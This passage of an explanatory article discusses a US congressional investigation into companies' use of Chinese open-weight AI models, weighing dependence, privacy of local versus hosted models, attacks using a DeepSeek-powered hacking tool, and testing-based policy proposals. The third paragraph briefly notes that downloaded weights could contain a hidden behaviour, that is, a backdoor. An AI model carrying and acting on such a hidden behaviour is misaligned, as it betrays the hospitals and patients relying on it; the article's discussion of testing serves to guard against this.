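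On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation in which they questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their 12 recommendations, including a public inventory format for the models inside a product and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The US government counts healthcare as critical infrastructure, but it is unclear whether formatting radiology reports would count as a sensitive function.

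The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through rural American networks because it was cheap and later cost the government $5 billion to replace. The comparison is sound with respect to dependence, because a hospital that has built its software and training around one model would need months to replace it. The committees also note that some newer licences require large customers to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

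The comparison with telecoms equipment works less well for control. Telecoms equipment usually needs software updates from its maker, whereas a downloaded model changes only if its user changes it, and a hospital can run it without internet access. This keeps patient data from the developer, but the weights could still contain a hidden behaviour. DeepSeek's hosted service is a greater privacy risk than a local copy of the same model because customers' text goes to the company.

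The committees also cite attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These attacks are a reason to improve defences, but they have little bearing on which models a hospital should buy, because procurement rules don't affect which models criminals use.

Two writers for the legal forum Just Security proposed less sweeping policies. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require safety tests for models from every country. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, rejects both a ban and inaction. Testing could also catch faults in American models.

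If a US hospital had to give up Chinese models, it would probably lose a few months of progress. Village calculates that the best new American open-weight models typically arrive three months after a Chinese model of the same level. The hospital could train an American model such as gpt-oss or Gemma 4 on the examples it had already labelled, but it would have to repeat its tests and, for a medical device, possibly get approval again.
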